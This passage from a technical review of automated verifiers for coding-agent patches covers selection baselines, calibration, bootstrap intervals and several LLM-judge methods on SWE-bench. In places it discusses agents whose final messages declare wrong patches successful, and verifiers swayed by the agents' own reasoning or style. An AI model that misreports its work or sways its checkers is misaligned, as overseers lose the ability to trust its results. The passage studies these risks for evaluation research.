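Many studies instead test a verifier by selection, as Song and colleagues did. The verifier picks the highest-scoring of several attempts at each task, and the hidden tests determine how many of the chosen patches are correct. The lower reference point is the average solve rate of the candidates, which is what a random choice would achieve. The upper one is the share of tasks with at least one correct candidate. The result is the share of the gap between them that the verifier closes:

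$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{selected} - \text{average}}{\text{best possible} - \text{average}}$$

In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 nano attempt each task in SWE-bench Verified eight times. At least one attempt was correct on 79.0% of the tasks, and their selector chose a correct patch on 76.4%. A separate single run resolved 67.0%, so the selector gained 9.4 of a possible 12.0 points (78.3%) over that baseline. The average of the eight attempts would be a better baseline because it comes from the same candidates and is less subject to luck.

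The test separates failures of the agent from failures of the verifier. On 21.0% of the tasks, none of the eight patches was correct, so no verifier could have succeeded. On another 2.6%, there was a correct patch but the selector didn't choose it. Sunkaraneni and colleagues also gave a selector more information about the repository without changing the set of patches, which Qwen3.6-27B had written. The share of the gap closed rose from 24% to 40%, an improvement that must have come from selection.

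When the candidate patches come from different agents, the choice of baseline can change the result considerably. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, combined the patches of six agents on SWE-bench Verified. The best agent resolved 396 tasks, and 443 tasks had at least one correct patch. Their method resolved 426, which is 96% of 443 and 38 more than random choice. It closed 69% of the gap between random choice and 443, and 64% of the gap between the best agent and 443. The last figure matters most to a team that could use the best agent alone. The method can also merge parts of several patches, so 443 is not a strict upper limit for it.

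The selection test doesn't measure whether the verifier would reject a bad patch. If all the candidates for a task are wrong, the verifier still has to choose one, and giving that patch a score of 0.99 doesn't lower the verifier's result on the test. A system that merged the chosen patch would introduce a defect.

The test also never compares scores across tasks. Adding 0.3 to every score for one task would not change which patch the verifier chooses, but it could push wrong patches over a fixed acceptance threshold. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, distinguishes verifiers that score patches separately, which need a calibrated scale, from those that only compare patches, which do not.

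### Equal selection, unequal rewards

*SWE-RM*, by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba's Qwen team, describes two execution-free verifiers that performed almost equally well at selection but very differently as rewards. Each verifier reads the trajectory and patch and answers whether the agent resolved the issue. Its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

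| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from selection | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
| AUC | 76.4% | 66.9% |
| ECE | 0.077 | 0.210 |
| Result as a reward | Steady improvement | Instability, then collapse |
| Training examples | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Correct to wrong examples | 2:1 | 1:4 |
| Agents behind the examples | Qwen3-Coder and Claude | Claude only |
| Task collections | Several | One |

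The researchers attribute the collapse to B's weaker ranking and calibration. In reinforcement learning, every attempt receives a reward, so the verifier's mistakes matter even when they don't change which attempt ranks first. Across pairs of one correct and one wrong attempt, B scored the wrong one higher about a third of the time, and A did so about a quarter of the time.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it. The training data for A and B differed in three respects, so it is unclear whether ranking, calibration or something else caused the collapse. Like Zeng and colleagues' method, the training method also compared attempts only within a task, so an error that shifts all of a task's scores equally could lower the AUC or raise the ECE without affecting training. The safer conclusion is that a good selection result does not guarantee a good reward.

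The researchers then trained a larger verifier, also called SWE-RM, and tested four rewards, the best of which combined the verifier's score with the test results. An attempt that passed the tests received 1 plus the score, a failed attempt received only the score, and an unfinished one received the score minus 0.5. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the verifier could not rank a failed attempt above a successful one, so it mainly distinguished attempts with the same test result.

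With the combined reward, the agent resolved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, against 51.8% with tests alone, a difference of 15 tasks. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it resolved 35.7% with the combined reward, 33.3% with tests alone and 33.0% with the verifier alone. A poorly calibrated verifier with comparable selection results led to only 21.0%. On three other benchmarks, the combined reward was again the best and the poorly calibrated verifier by far the worst. That verifier was trained on only 5,000 examples, so poor calibration may not be the only reason for its results.

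### Which training choices mattered

The researchers also varied the training data and tested each verifier on 32 attempts per task. For attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, the ratio of correct to wrong training examples had a much clearer effect on calibration than on selection:

| Correct to wrong examples | AUC | ECE | Resolved after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 75.5% | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 73.4% | 0.157 | 70.2% |
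| 1:2 | 73.6% | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 74.2% | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 73.8% | 0.541 | 70.6% |

A team that looked only at selection would choose the 1:4 ratio, which beats 2:1 by just four tasks out of 500 but has more than twice the calibration error (ECE). Qwen3-Coder-Max resolves about two thirds of the tasks, so a verifier trained mostly on failures may predict too many failures. This cannot fully explain the difference in ECE, because 2:1 also gave the lowest ECE for Qwen3-Coder-Flash, which resolves only about half.

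More training data improved calibration, with the ECE falling from 0.481 with 500 examples to 0.067 with 100,000, though not at every step. Verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes made worse selections as the number of candidates grew, because a single wrong patch with a very high score can be chosen over correct ones. Selection improved little beyond 25,000 examples.

The verifier also needed enough room to read the whole trajectory. With room for 32,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), it could score only 12.5% of the trajectories, and selection reached 67.4%. With 256,000 tokens, it could score all of them, and selection reached 74.4%. The last doubling, from 128,000 tokens, let it score only another 0.5% of the trajectories but raised selection by 1.4 points, so part of that gain may be chance.

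Where the examples came from mattered less. Mixing attempts by Qwen3-Coder and Claude gave the highest AUC for both Qwen agents, but for Qwen3-Coder-Max it gave the lowest selection result of the three options. Using only SWE-rebench tasks gave the highest AUC. Adding two other task collections left selection unchanged and slightly lowered the calibration error.

A good AUC does not guarantee good selection either. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the older SWE-Gym verifier had an AUC of 77.6%, almost the same as SWE-RM's 78.3%. But selecting attempts with the SWE-Gym verifier resolved only 51.2% of tasks, slightly below the 51.6% for a single attempt, while selecting with SWE-RM resolved 62.0%. The SWE-Gym verifier may have been better at recognising easy tasks than correct patches. It also has a limit of 32,000 tokens, so it probably could not score many of the attempts.

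### Resampling whole tasks

These AUC figures come from 16,000 trajectories on only 500 tasks. A judge that misunderstands an issue is likely to misjudge many patches for it, so 32 patches for one task carry less information than 32 patches for different tasks. When each task has *k* patches and the judge's errors on the same task have a correlation of *ρ*, *n* patches are worth roughly *n*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With 32 patches per task and a correlation of 0.5, the 16,000 trajectories are worth about 970 independent ones. A confidence interval that treats all 16,000 as independent would be about four times too narrow.

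The bootstrap avoids this if it resamples whole tasks. For a test with 500 tasks, each round draws 500 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the measures from all the patches for each drawn task. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. When comparing two judges, each round must use the same drawn tasks for both, and the interval is for the difference between them. Li used 2,000 rounds and the same draws for all agents and judges.

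Lu, Wang and colleagues used 10,000 rounds and kept the number of tasks from each source benchmark fixed. Their strictest measure is the share of tasks on which an agent's tests reproduce the issue and give the right verdict on every patch. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 9.2% (interval 7.0% to 11.5%). Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.9%, and a paired test found no significant difference between the two, even though the collection has more than 80,000 patches.

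The bootstrap for a corrected solve rate must also account for uncertainty in *s* and *f*. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to reviews of scientific papers. In each round, it resamples whole papers and draws new values for the judge's error rates. For patches, the bootstrap would resample tasks instead of papers. The study draws the error rates as if the labelled cases were independent, so if several labelled patches belong to the same task, the bootstrap should resample tasks in the labelled sample too.

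Tasks from the same repository are also related, but SWE-bench Verified has too few repositories for resampling them to work well. A simpler check is to leave out one repository at a time and recalculate the result. If a judge's lead disappears without Django, the test has mainly shown that the judge does better than the others on Django tasks.

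## Judges that read the patch or the log

A judge that never opens the repository is the cheapest kind to run because it needs no tools or test environment. It bases its verdict on the text in its prompt, which may contain only the issue and the patch, or also the reference patch or the full trajectory. More text lets a judge detect more kinds of fault, but some of that text can mislead it, such as an agent's claim that its patch works.

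### The issue and the patch

A judge given the issue and the diff can check whether an edit addresses the reported behaviour and whether the new lines make sense together. This information is enough to reject Claude 2's patch for the astropy task, because the diff alone shows that "READ SERR" will stop matching.

The judge cannot look up anything outside the diff, such as the second definition of `format` in the Django date example. Django's code is public, so the judge may have seen that definition in training, but it won't have seen the code of a private project. Its accuracy on famous libraries may therefore overstate its accuracy on a company's own code.

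The verdicts are also somewhat unstable. Li sent the same issues and patches to the same judges again much later. The two verdicts agreed for 92.4% of patches with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 90.5% with GPT-6 Sol and 88.5% with GPT-5 mini. Some of the changes may come from updates by the providers, but a team that uses such a judge should expect roughly one verdict in ten to change if it asks again.

### Adding the reference patch

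The reference patch shows the judge which behaviour the developers changed, including details that the issue leaves out, such as the "NO" marker in the astropy task. Like Zeng and colleagues' verifier, a judge that needs the reference patch can score benchmarks but not review new work. It still cannot tell whether the candidate patch compiles, and it may reject a correct patch because it differs from the reference.

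In *PATCHEVAL*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared such judges with real test runs on 230 known security vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python projects. For each vulnerability, they built a sandbox with a test that attempts the attack and tests of the program's normal functions. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one patch per vulnerability. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 then judged these patches. For each one, the judge received the patch, information about the vulnerability, and the developers' fix, from which security researchers had removed unrelated edits.

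The judges agreed with the tests on 76% to 81% of the patches. About four fifths of the patches were wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored about the same.

Wei and colleagues do not report the two error rates separately, but their counts are enough to calculate them. GPT-4.1 wrote 43 patches that passed all the tests. The GPT-4.1 judge accepted 32 patches and disagreed with the tests on 43 of 228. If *x* is the number of false acceptances and *y* the number of false rejections, then *x* + *y* = 43. Subtracting the patches that passed from those the judge accepted gives *x* − *y* = 32 − 43 = −11, so *x* is 16 and *y* is 27. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table. The agreement rates fit totals of 228 or 229 patches, so one or two seem to be missing from each comparison.

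| Judge | Author of the patches | Agreement with tests | Agreement if all rejected | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | 81.1% | 81.1% | 27 of 43 | 16 of 185 |
| GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 77.2% | 38 of 52 | 16 of 176 |
| GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 80.3% | 80.8% | 29 of 44 | 16 of 185 |
| Gemini 2.5 | GPT-4.1 | 77.2% | 81.1% | 24 of 43 | 28 of 185 |
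| Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.6% | 77.2% | 32 of 52 | 19 of 176 |
| Gemini 2.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5% | 80.8% | 23 of 44 | 24 of 185 |

A judge did better than rejecting every patch in only one of the six comparisons, and only by a single patch. The verdicts still contain some information. Across all three patch authors, the GPT-4.1 judge accepted 32% of the correct patches and 9% of the wrong ones (a Youden index of 0.24), and the Gemini judge accepted 43% and 13% (0.30). Wei and colleagues conclude that a model judge can replace test runs where an approximate answer is enough. However, both judges rejected more than half of the correct patches, which makes them poor substitutes for most purposes.

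The choice of judge also changes the benchmark's results. Wei and colleagues had the same two judges assess patches for a larger set of 1,000 vulnerabilities, most of which have no sandbox. The estimated repair rate for GPT-4.1's patches was 16.0% with the GPT-4.1 judge and 25.4% with the Gemini judge.

In one false acceptance, the judge approved a patch for a vulnerability in Grafana, a dashboard program. The vulnerability was in the code that assembles the connection details for a MySQL database. The patch used a safer library type to assemble them, and the judge accepted it because this prevents an attacker from injecting text. But the patch also called functions from the `url` package, which the file did not import, so the program did not compile. According to Wei and colleagues, false rejections typically involve patches that reach the same security goal with different code.

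Wei and colleagues' judges rejected most correct patches, while Li's judges, which had no reference patch, mostly erred by accepting wrong ones. The question may explain part of this difference. Wei and colleagues asked whether a patch was equivalent to the developers' fix, and that wording makes any departure from the fix look like a fault. The tasks and models also differed. Both sets of judges date from 2025, so newer models may do better with the same prompt.

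### What a trajectory adds

A trajectory shows the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and their output. If the agent printed the part of the Django file that defines `format`, a judge that reads the log can find the mistake without access to the repository. The judge can also detect a failing test the agent ignored or an accidental edit it never reversed.

The log shows only the parts of the repository that the agent chose to look at. If the agent never opened the session middleware in the other Django example, the judge cannot see that this file needed a change. The agent also chose the tests in the log, and Xu and Wu found that many of them would pass even on the original buggy code. *SWE-RM* found that some logs exceed the judge's input limit. The log also contains the agent's reasoning, in which a wrong assumption may sound convincing.

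### Finer scores from a general model

Judges often give the same score to a good run and a bad one. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, reduce this problem without training a new model. Their method compares two trajectories for the same task in one prompt and changes the usual scoring in three ways.

The first change makes the score finer by averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token before it produces one, but an ordinary judge reports only the most likely score. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 5, a judge gives one run a 55% chance of a 4 and a 45% chance of a 5, and another run a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. An ordinary judge would give both runs a 4, but the averages are 4.45 and 3.6, which puts the first run ahead. Kwok and colleagues use this average on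 a 20-level scale, with levels written as letters so that each is a single token.

They also repeat each scoring several times and average the results, which reduces random variation but not errors that the judge makes every time. Finally, they replace the general question of whether the run is correct with three narrower ones. These ask whether the run meets every requirement of the task, whether its final output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure. Let *s*(*c*, *k*) be the probability-weighted average level that a run receives for criterion *c* on repetition *k*. With *C* criteria and *K* repetitions, the run's final score is the plain average of these values:

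$$R = \frac{\sum_{c,k} s(c,k)}{C \times K}$$

Kwok and colleagues tested each change on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of long tasks in a command-line environment, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. They measured accuracy as how often the judge scored a successful run above a failed run for the same task. Accuracy rose from 73.1% with the coarsest scoring to 77.5% with the finest, and from 74.7% when the judge scored once to about 77.5% when it scored 16 times. Each criterion alone gave 75.2% to 76.4%, and the three together gave 78.3%. An ordinary judge that scored each pair once gave ties in 26.7% of comparisons, while the averaged scores produced none.

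Removing ties can introduce mistakes. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to speed up a database query without changing its result. In the successful run, the agent compared the new query's output with the original's on the real database. In the failed run, it compared them on a database it had created itself. Over 100 repetitions, the ordinary five-level judge scored the successful run higher 12 times, tied the two 88 times and never scored the failed run higher. The 20-level average favored the successful run 77 times and the failed one 23 times. Breaking the ties at random would make the ordinary judge right about 56 times, so the finer score is better for selecting a run. A user who would rather send uncertain cases to a person might prefer the ties.

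To choose among several runs, the method turns the two scores, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, into a preference:

$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_i-R_j)}}$$

The difference between two such scores is at most 1, so the preference cannot exceed 73%. The method uses this preference as a weight when adding up comparisons, and it is not the probability that a run is correct.

Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation when there are many candidate runs. Kwok and colleagues instead arrange the runs in a random ring and compare only neighbours. Each run appears once in the first position and once in the second, which cancels a judge's preference for either position. They then compare all the runs with the few leaders from that round. For 20 runs and two leaders, the two rounds take 57 comparisons in total, instead of 190.

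### How much the selection gained

On SWE-bench Verified, the method chose among three patches per task, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The judge was again Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model than Gemini 3 Flash.

| | Resolved | Tasks out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three models | 76.1% | about 381 |
| Best single model (Claude Opus 4.5) | 76.8% | 384 |
| Selected by the method | 78.2% | 391 |
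| Best possible selection | 84.4% | 422 |

Compared with a random choice, the method gained 2.1 of a possible 8.3 points, or 25%. Compared with using Claude Opus 4.5 for every task, it gained 1.4 of a possible 7.6 points, or 18%. That 1.4-point gain is seven more tasks, which could be due to chance. The method failed to choose a correct patch on 31 other tasks where there was one. With eight repetitions and three criteria, each pair takes 24 scorings, so three candidates need at least 72 per task.

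The result is also hard to attribute to any one part of the method. The comparisons of finer scores, repetition and criteria all come from Terminal-Bench. Selection among five runs by GPT-5.5 there raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5% and closed 38% of the gap. A fair test on SWE-bench would have an ordinary judge select from the same three patches with the same number of calls.

Kwok and colleagues also propose using the score to track an agent's progress during a run. They scored successive portions of Terminal-Bench runs and calculated the rank correlation between the scores and the order of the steps, where 1 means that the score rises at every step. The correlation averaged 0.85 for successful runs and 0.77 for failed ones. The score therefore tends to rise even during failed runs, so a rising score is weak evidence that the final patch will be correct.

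### Guessing the issue from the patch

A judge that reads the issue first may see in the patch what it expects to see. RETRACE, the method that Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*, propose, withholds the issue for part of the review. It uses the same model as the agent and works in three steps:

1. From the issue and the trajectory, but without the final patch, the model reconstructs the agent's argument: the evidence it found, its reasoning and the repair it intended to make.
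2. From the patch and the trajectory, with the issue and any restatement of it removed, the model describes the problem that the patch appears to solve.
3. The model compares this description with the real issue and calls them the same, partly the same or different. It also checks whether the patch carries out the intended repair.

If the checks find a mismatch, the agent receives a list of corrections and tries again until the patch passes or the agent has used up its allowed revisions.

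The second step should catch a patch that fixes a neighbouring problem or only part of the reported one. It is less suited to catching a patch that targets the right problem but doesn't fix it. In the Django date example, anyone reading the faulty line would infer that the patch is meant to repair two-digit years, which matches the issue, but the patch crashes on every date. The separation is also incomplete, because the agent chose which files to open after reading the issue, and the trajectory still shows those choices.

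The table shows the agents' results on SWE-bench Verified alone, with RETRACE, and with Self-Refine, an older method in which the model reviews its patch against the issue and revises it. The OpenHands rows cover 120 of the 500 tasks, chosen at random.

| Scaffold and model | Tasks | Agent alone | Self-Refine | RETRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini | 500 | 56.2% | 54.8% | 63.2% |
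| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax M2.5 | 500 | 75.8% | 74.0% | 79.4% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 mini | 120 | 37.5% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax M2.5 | 120 | 62.5% | 64.2% | 70.0% |

On mini-SWE-agent, RETRACE improved the results while an ordinary review made them slightly worse, so RETRACE's gain there did not come merely from a further attempt. On OpenHands with GPT-5 mini, a further attempt probably accounts for most of the gain, because Self-Refine resolved 19 more tasks than the agent alone and RETRACE resolved only four more than Self-Refine. Li and colleagues ran each configuration once, so the four-task difference could easily be due to chance.

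They also tested the steps separately with mini-SWE-agent and GPT-5 mini on the 120 tasks. The agent alone resolved 60. Adding either the forward or the backward reconstruction raised this to 68, and the full method reached 73. Each reconstruction resolved six tasks that the other did not, which suggests they catch partly different mistakes.

None of these figures measures the accuracy of RETRACE's verdicts. The resolve rate depends on the verdict, the quality of the corrections and the agent's ability to follow them. RETRACE might reject many correct patches with little effect on the resolve rate, as long as the agent's revisions leave them working. Anyone who wants to use it as a judge would need to compare its verdict on each initial patch with a reference label.

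### Turning "yes" into a score

Researchers can train a verifier on runs with known results instead of prompting a general model. *SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides an early example. Its verifier takes the task and the trajectory as input and outputs YES or NO to indicate whether the agent resolved the issue. It is trained to predict YES after successful runs and NO after failed ones.

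The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO, as in the later *SWE-RM*. Suppose that for one run the model gives YES a probability of 0.60 and NO 0.20, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens. The score is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. Another run with 0.50 and 0.30 scores 0.625. Both answers would be YES, but the first run ranks higher.

The score looks like a probability of success, but whether it matches the actual success rate depends on the training data, as the calibration results of *SWE-RM* showed. The score also comes without an explanation, so a user cannot tell whether it reflects the code or something else in the log.

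*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combines a text verifier of this kind with generated tests. A separate model writes tests for the issue, and the system runs each candidate patch on them. These tests often give a correct and a wrong patch the same result. The text verifier gives them different scores, but it often relies on stylistic features. The combination keeps the candidates that the text verifier ranks highest and uses the test results to help choose among them. On SWE-bench Verified, each method alone levelled off at 42% to 43%, while the two together reached 51%. The gain suggests that their mistakes overlap only partly. Unlike the text verifier alone, the combination must run each patch, so it needs a working environment for every repository.

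### Training on pairs of runs

Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-CRITIX*, trained a verifier with 30 billion parameters to read a trajectory, write an analysis that explains its verdict, and then answer yes or no. Their data come from a public collection of 258,000 trajectories for 51,000 issues, each with a test result. They removed runs without a patch and runs longer than 64,000 tokens, and set aside 20% of the issues for the final test.

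For the first stage of training, Hu and Chong selected 10,390 runs in pairs, each with one successful and one failed run on the same issue. GPT-5.5 compared the two runs in each pair and wrote down what each agent did, what mistakes it made and why it succeeded or failed. Hu and Chong rewrote each comparison as an analysis of a single run, because in practice a verifier will often have only one run to judge. They then trained their model to imitate these analyses.

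Pairs help isolate what made the difference, since both agents faced the same issue. But GPT-5.5 could compare the two runs when it wrote its analyses, so some of the reasons it gave may be hard to recognise in a single run. The trained model may learn to produce such explanations without good evidence.

The second stage was reinforcement learning on the much larger remainder of the training data, with equal numbers of successes and failures. The model received a reward of +1 if its verdict matched the tests and −1 otherwise. The reward did not depend on the analysis, so a correct verdict received +1 even if the reasoning behind it was bad. Hu and Chong have not yet checked whether the analyses are sound.

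Before training, the model rejected only 68 of the 43,445 test runs, and many of its answers were unusable. After the first stage of training, its false rejection rate was 33% and its false acceptance rate 38%. The second stage, reinforcement learning, lowered the false rejection rate to 15% but the false acceptance rate only to 36%, so most of the improvement in that stage came from recognising correct work.

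The results of the final model also varied between the three collections from which the tasks came:

| Task collection | Test runs | Accuracy | Accuracy of accepting everything | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 5,846 | 62% | 68% | 33% | 48% |
| SWE-rebench | 11,872 | 78% | 65% | 21% | 23% |
| SWE-smith | 25,727 | 82% | 66% | 8% | 39% |
| All | 43,445 | 78% | 66% | 15% | 36% |

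On R2E-Gym tasks, the verifier was less accurate than accepting every run. Hu and Chong suggest that this may be because there was less training data from this collection. Accuracy was highest on SWE-smith, but the Youden index was slightly higher on SWE-rebench (0.56 against 0.53) because the verifier accepted far fewer failed runs there. The overall figure of 78% mostly reflects SWE-smith, which supplied 59% of the test runs.

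The test does not measure how accuracy varies between agents, because a single agent, OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder-480B, produced every run in both the training and test data. Hu and Chong split the data by issue, not by repository, so the verifier may have been trained on other runs from the same projects. The test also excludes runs longer than 64,000 tokens, so it probably lacks some of the hardest cases. Error rates will probably differ with another agent or on a team's own code, so the team would need to measure them before using the verifier.

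### Does the agent's own account mislead the judge?

Agents usually finish a run with a message that describes the fix and often declares it a success. Such a message could persuade a judge to accept a wrong patch. Li cites *R2E-Gym* and another study as evidence that execution-free critics rely on features of the trajectory such as the agent's own reasoning. He also cites research in which confident closing messages from customer-service agents misled judges.

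An ablation like the one in *R2E-Gym* removes part of a verifier's input and measures how the verifier's performance changes. If performance falls without the agent's reasoning, the verifier was using it, but was not necessarily misled by it. The reasoning can contain useful information, for example that the agent gave up on one of the requirements. The harm would be that the verifier wrongly accepts more patches when it can read the agent's reasoning.

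Li tested for this effect directly with a randomised experiment on patches from 21 agents for 100 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Three judges assessed each patch under three conditions, in random order:

- the issue and the patch only
- the same, with the agent's own final message about that patch
- the same, with a final message that the agent had written about a different issue

The last condition is a placebo that tests whether any extra text from the agent changes the verdict. The table shows how much acceptance changed when the judge could read the agent's own message, compared with seeing the patch alone. Each judge assessed about 820 failed patches per condition.

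| Judge | Change on failed patches (95% interval) | Change on correct patches |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.47 points (−4.16 to +0.99) | −0.47 points |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.49 points (−2.84 to +1.67) | −0.39 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.61 points (−1.83 to +3.51) | −0.39 points |

The message did not measurably increase any judge's false acceptances. Replacing the placebo with the real message also had no clear effect, changing acceptance of failed patches by between −1.22 and +0.73 points. The intervals allow for a small increase, up to 3.5 points for GPT-6 Sol, which is small compared with false acceptance rates that were already 40% or more. An average near zero could also hide opposite effects for different agents. Gemini's results showed some sign of this, but it came from one of several exploratory tests, with few failed patches per agent.

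The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different judges and different text. *R2E-Gym*'s verifier was trained on labelled runs, so it could pick up any feature of the agents' writing that correlated with success, including tone. Li's judges were general models without this training. They were also given only a short final message, whereas a full trajectory contains the agent's reasoning at every step, mixed with the evidence that a judge needs. Li's experiment did not examine whether an agent that repeatedly calls a test conclusive may influence how a judge interprets the test's output.

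The same design would work for full logs. Each log would have three versions: one complete, one with the commands and outputs but not the agent's reasoning, and one with the reasoning replaced by neutral text of similar length. If false acceptances rise with the real reasoning, the judge should read the log without it. Otherwise, removing it would only take away information.

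## Judges that inspect the repository

A judge with access to the repository can look up what a diff leaves out, such as which function a name refers to, what calls the changed code and what the existing tests check. An agent with this access found the second `format` function in the Django date example. But searching takes many more model calls than reading a diff, and a judge can still look in the wrong place.

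### Reading code and running it

Most of these judges search and open files but never run the patched code, so they need a copy of the repository but not its dependencies. Their conclusions about what the code does are therefore predictions. Ugare and Chandra let their agent run its own short Python scripts, for example to find out how a regular expression treats an unusual input, but not the project's code or tests.

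*SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes SWE-Judge, which reads and runs code. It first uses the issue and the official patch to list the cause of the bug, the expected behaviour and the important edge cases. It reviews the candidate patch against this list, then runs the tests and reads the raw log instead of relying on a fixed program to extract the results. Reading the log directly could avoid errors like the one in django-13710, where such a program misread a test's name. SWE-Judge scores the review and the test run separately, each from 0 to 2, so a patch still gets a review score if the environment fails and nothing can run.

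SWE-Judge needs the official patch, the official tests and a Docker container, so it still requires all the setup work that makes test runs laborious. Ugare and Chandra's certificate, the Dockerless verifier and the Agentic Rubrics method are attempts to avoid that work.

### A certificate for each verdict

Ugare and Chandra ask an agent whether two patches would produce the same test results. If one of them is the reference patch, which passes all the tests, the answer also shows whether the other patch resolves the task. The agent has up to 100 steps to search the repository with shell commands. Git is disabled, so the agent cannot look up the fix in the project's history.

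In the free-form version, the agent reasons however it likes and answers yes or no. In the other version, it must fill in a template, which Ugare and Chandra call a certificate:

1. State the definition: two patches are equivalent if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test gives the same result with both.
2. State the premises: what each patch changes and what the tests check.
3. For each test, predict whether it passes with each patch, and trace the code to justify the prediction.
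4. Examine the edge cases that the tests exercise.
5. If the patches differ, name a test that gives different results. If they do not, explain why no such test exists.
6. Draw the conclusion from the definition.

The third step makes it harder to guess, because an agent that has to trace a call must find the function's definition.

A certificate is written in ordinary language and no program checks it, so it is not a formal proof. In a separate test with questions about code, one agent traced five functions and found a case where a directory name could be empty. It concluded that the code needed a check for this, but it had missed another function that already handled the case. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) proposes a stricter method, with fixed rules for what counts as evidence. An observed fault counts only if the software around the agent can reproduce it.

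Ugare and Chandra first tested the certificate on their 170 difficult pairs of patches. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8% but increased the average number of steps from 10 to 28. The published percentages correspond to 100 equivalent pairs and 70 non-equivalent ones. Most of the gain came from fewer wrong claims of a difference, which fell from 22 to 7. Missed differences fell only from 15 to 12, and they are the more dangerous mistake because they lead a judge to accept patches that fail.

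The second test used the 200 patches by one agent, half of them correct, and compared each with the reference patch.

| Judge | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Steps with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call with the issue and both patches | 80.0% | 86.0% | 1 |
| Single call, plus the full contents of the changed files | 82.0% | 87.5% | 1 |
| Free-form agent | 84.5% | 87.0% | 20 |
| Agent with certificate | 91.5% | 93.0% | 38 |

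For Opus 4.5, free-form searching was no better than a single call with the changed files, but searching with the certificate reduced wrong verdicts from 26 to 14. For Sonnet 4.5, free-form searching helped slightly, and the certificate reduced wrong verdicts from 31 to 17. Access to the repository therefore seems to matter less than making the agent use it thoroughly. The test did not combine the certificate with a single call, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on the repository.

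### What changes when the tests are visible

In both experiments, the agent could read the hidden tests whose results it was predicting. The single call contained only the issue and the patches, so the rise from 86.0% to 93.0% reflects access to the tests and the repository as well as the certificate. Only the comparison between the two agents isolates the effect of the certificate.

Ugare and Chandra acknowledge that the need for tests limits their method. They announce an extension to tasks without visible tests but report no accuracy for patches in that setting. The closest evidence is their test of only 15 questions about code, where a similar template raised Opus 4.5's score from 78.3% to 87.0% but left Sonnet 4.5's at about 84% to 85%.

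Visible tests also lead a judge to repeat the tests' mistakes. The template limits the agent to edge cases that the tests exercise. An agent that followed it perfectly would predict that the faulty seaborn-3010 patch passes every test, and would accept it. This false acceptance would then be scored as correct, because the label comes from the tests.

### Questions drawn from the reference patch

Zeng and colleagues give Dockerless the reference patch but not the hidden tests. The verifier, a model with nine billion parameters, first reads the issue and the reference patch and writes two to four questions, for example about where the fix belongs, what the code should do or what else might break. A separate sub-agent for each question then searches the repository with read-only commands such as `grep` and returns an answer with file names and line numbers. Finally, the model reads the issue,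 both patches and the answers, and outputs 1 if it judges that the candidate patch solves the issue and 0 otherwise. The score is the probability of a 1 divided by the combined probability of a 1 and a 0, as with the SWE-Gym verifier.

A matplotlib issue about the colour of a label on the plot's axes shows how the answers can help. The reference patch added a helper variable, while the candidate put a condition directly into the existing line. The candidate passed the tests, but the DeepSWE Verifier, which doesn't search the repository, scored it 0.035. Dockerless scored it 0.996, with evidence that the fix covered both axes and kept the rules for inheriting a colour.

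The search may also miss code that only the candidate uses, because Zeng and colleagues' prompts for the questions and the sub-agents include the reference patch but not the candidate. For example, if a candidate calls a misleadingly named function that the reference patch avoids, the evidence may not cover that function.

To train the verifier, Zeng and colleagues had a larger model, GLM-5, carry out all three steps on patches with known test results. They kept the examples whose verdict matched the tests, which left 3,700 issues, and allowed at most four wrong patches for each correct one. They then trained a single model to write the questions, search and judge. The filter checks only the verdict, so an example with poor evidence and a lucky guess can pass, and examples that repeat a mistake in the tests pass too. They nevertheless argue that it teaches sound reasoning instead of lucky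 matches.

The evaluation used 500 patches for tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 276 for tasks in Multi-SWE-bench Flash, which covers several programming languages. Half of the 776 patches were correct. The table shows each judge's AUC.

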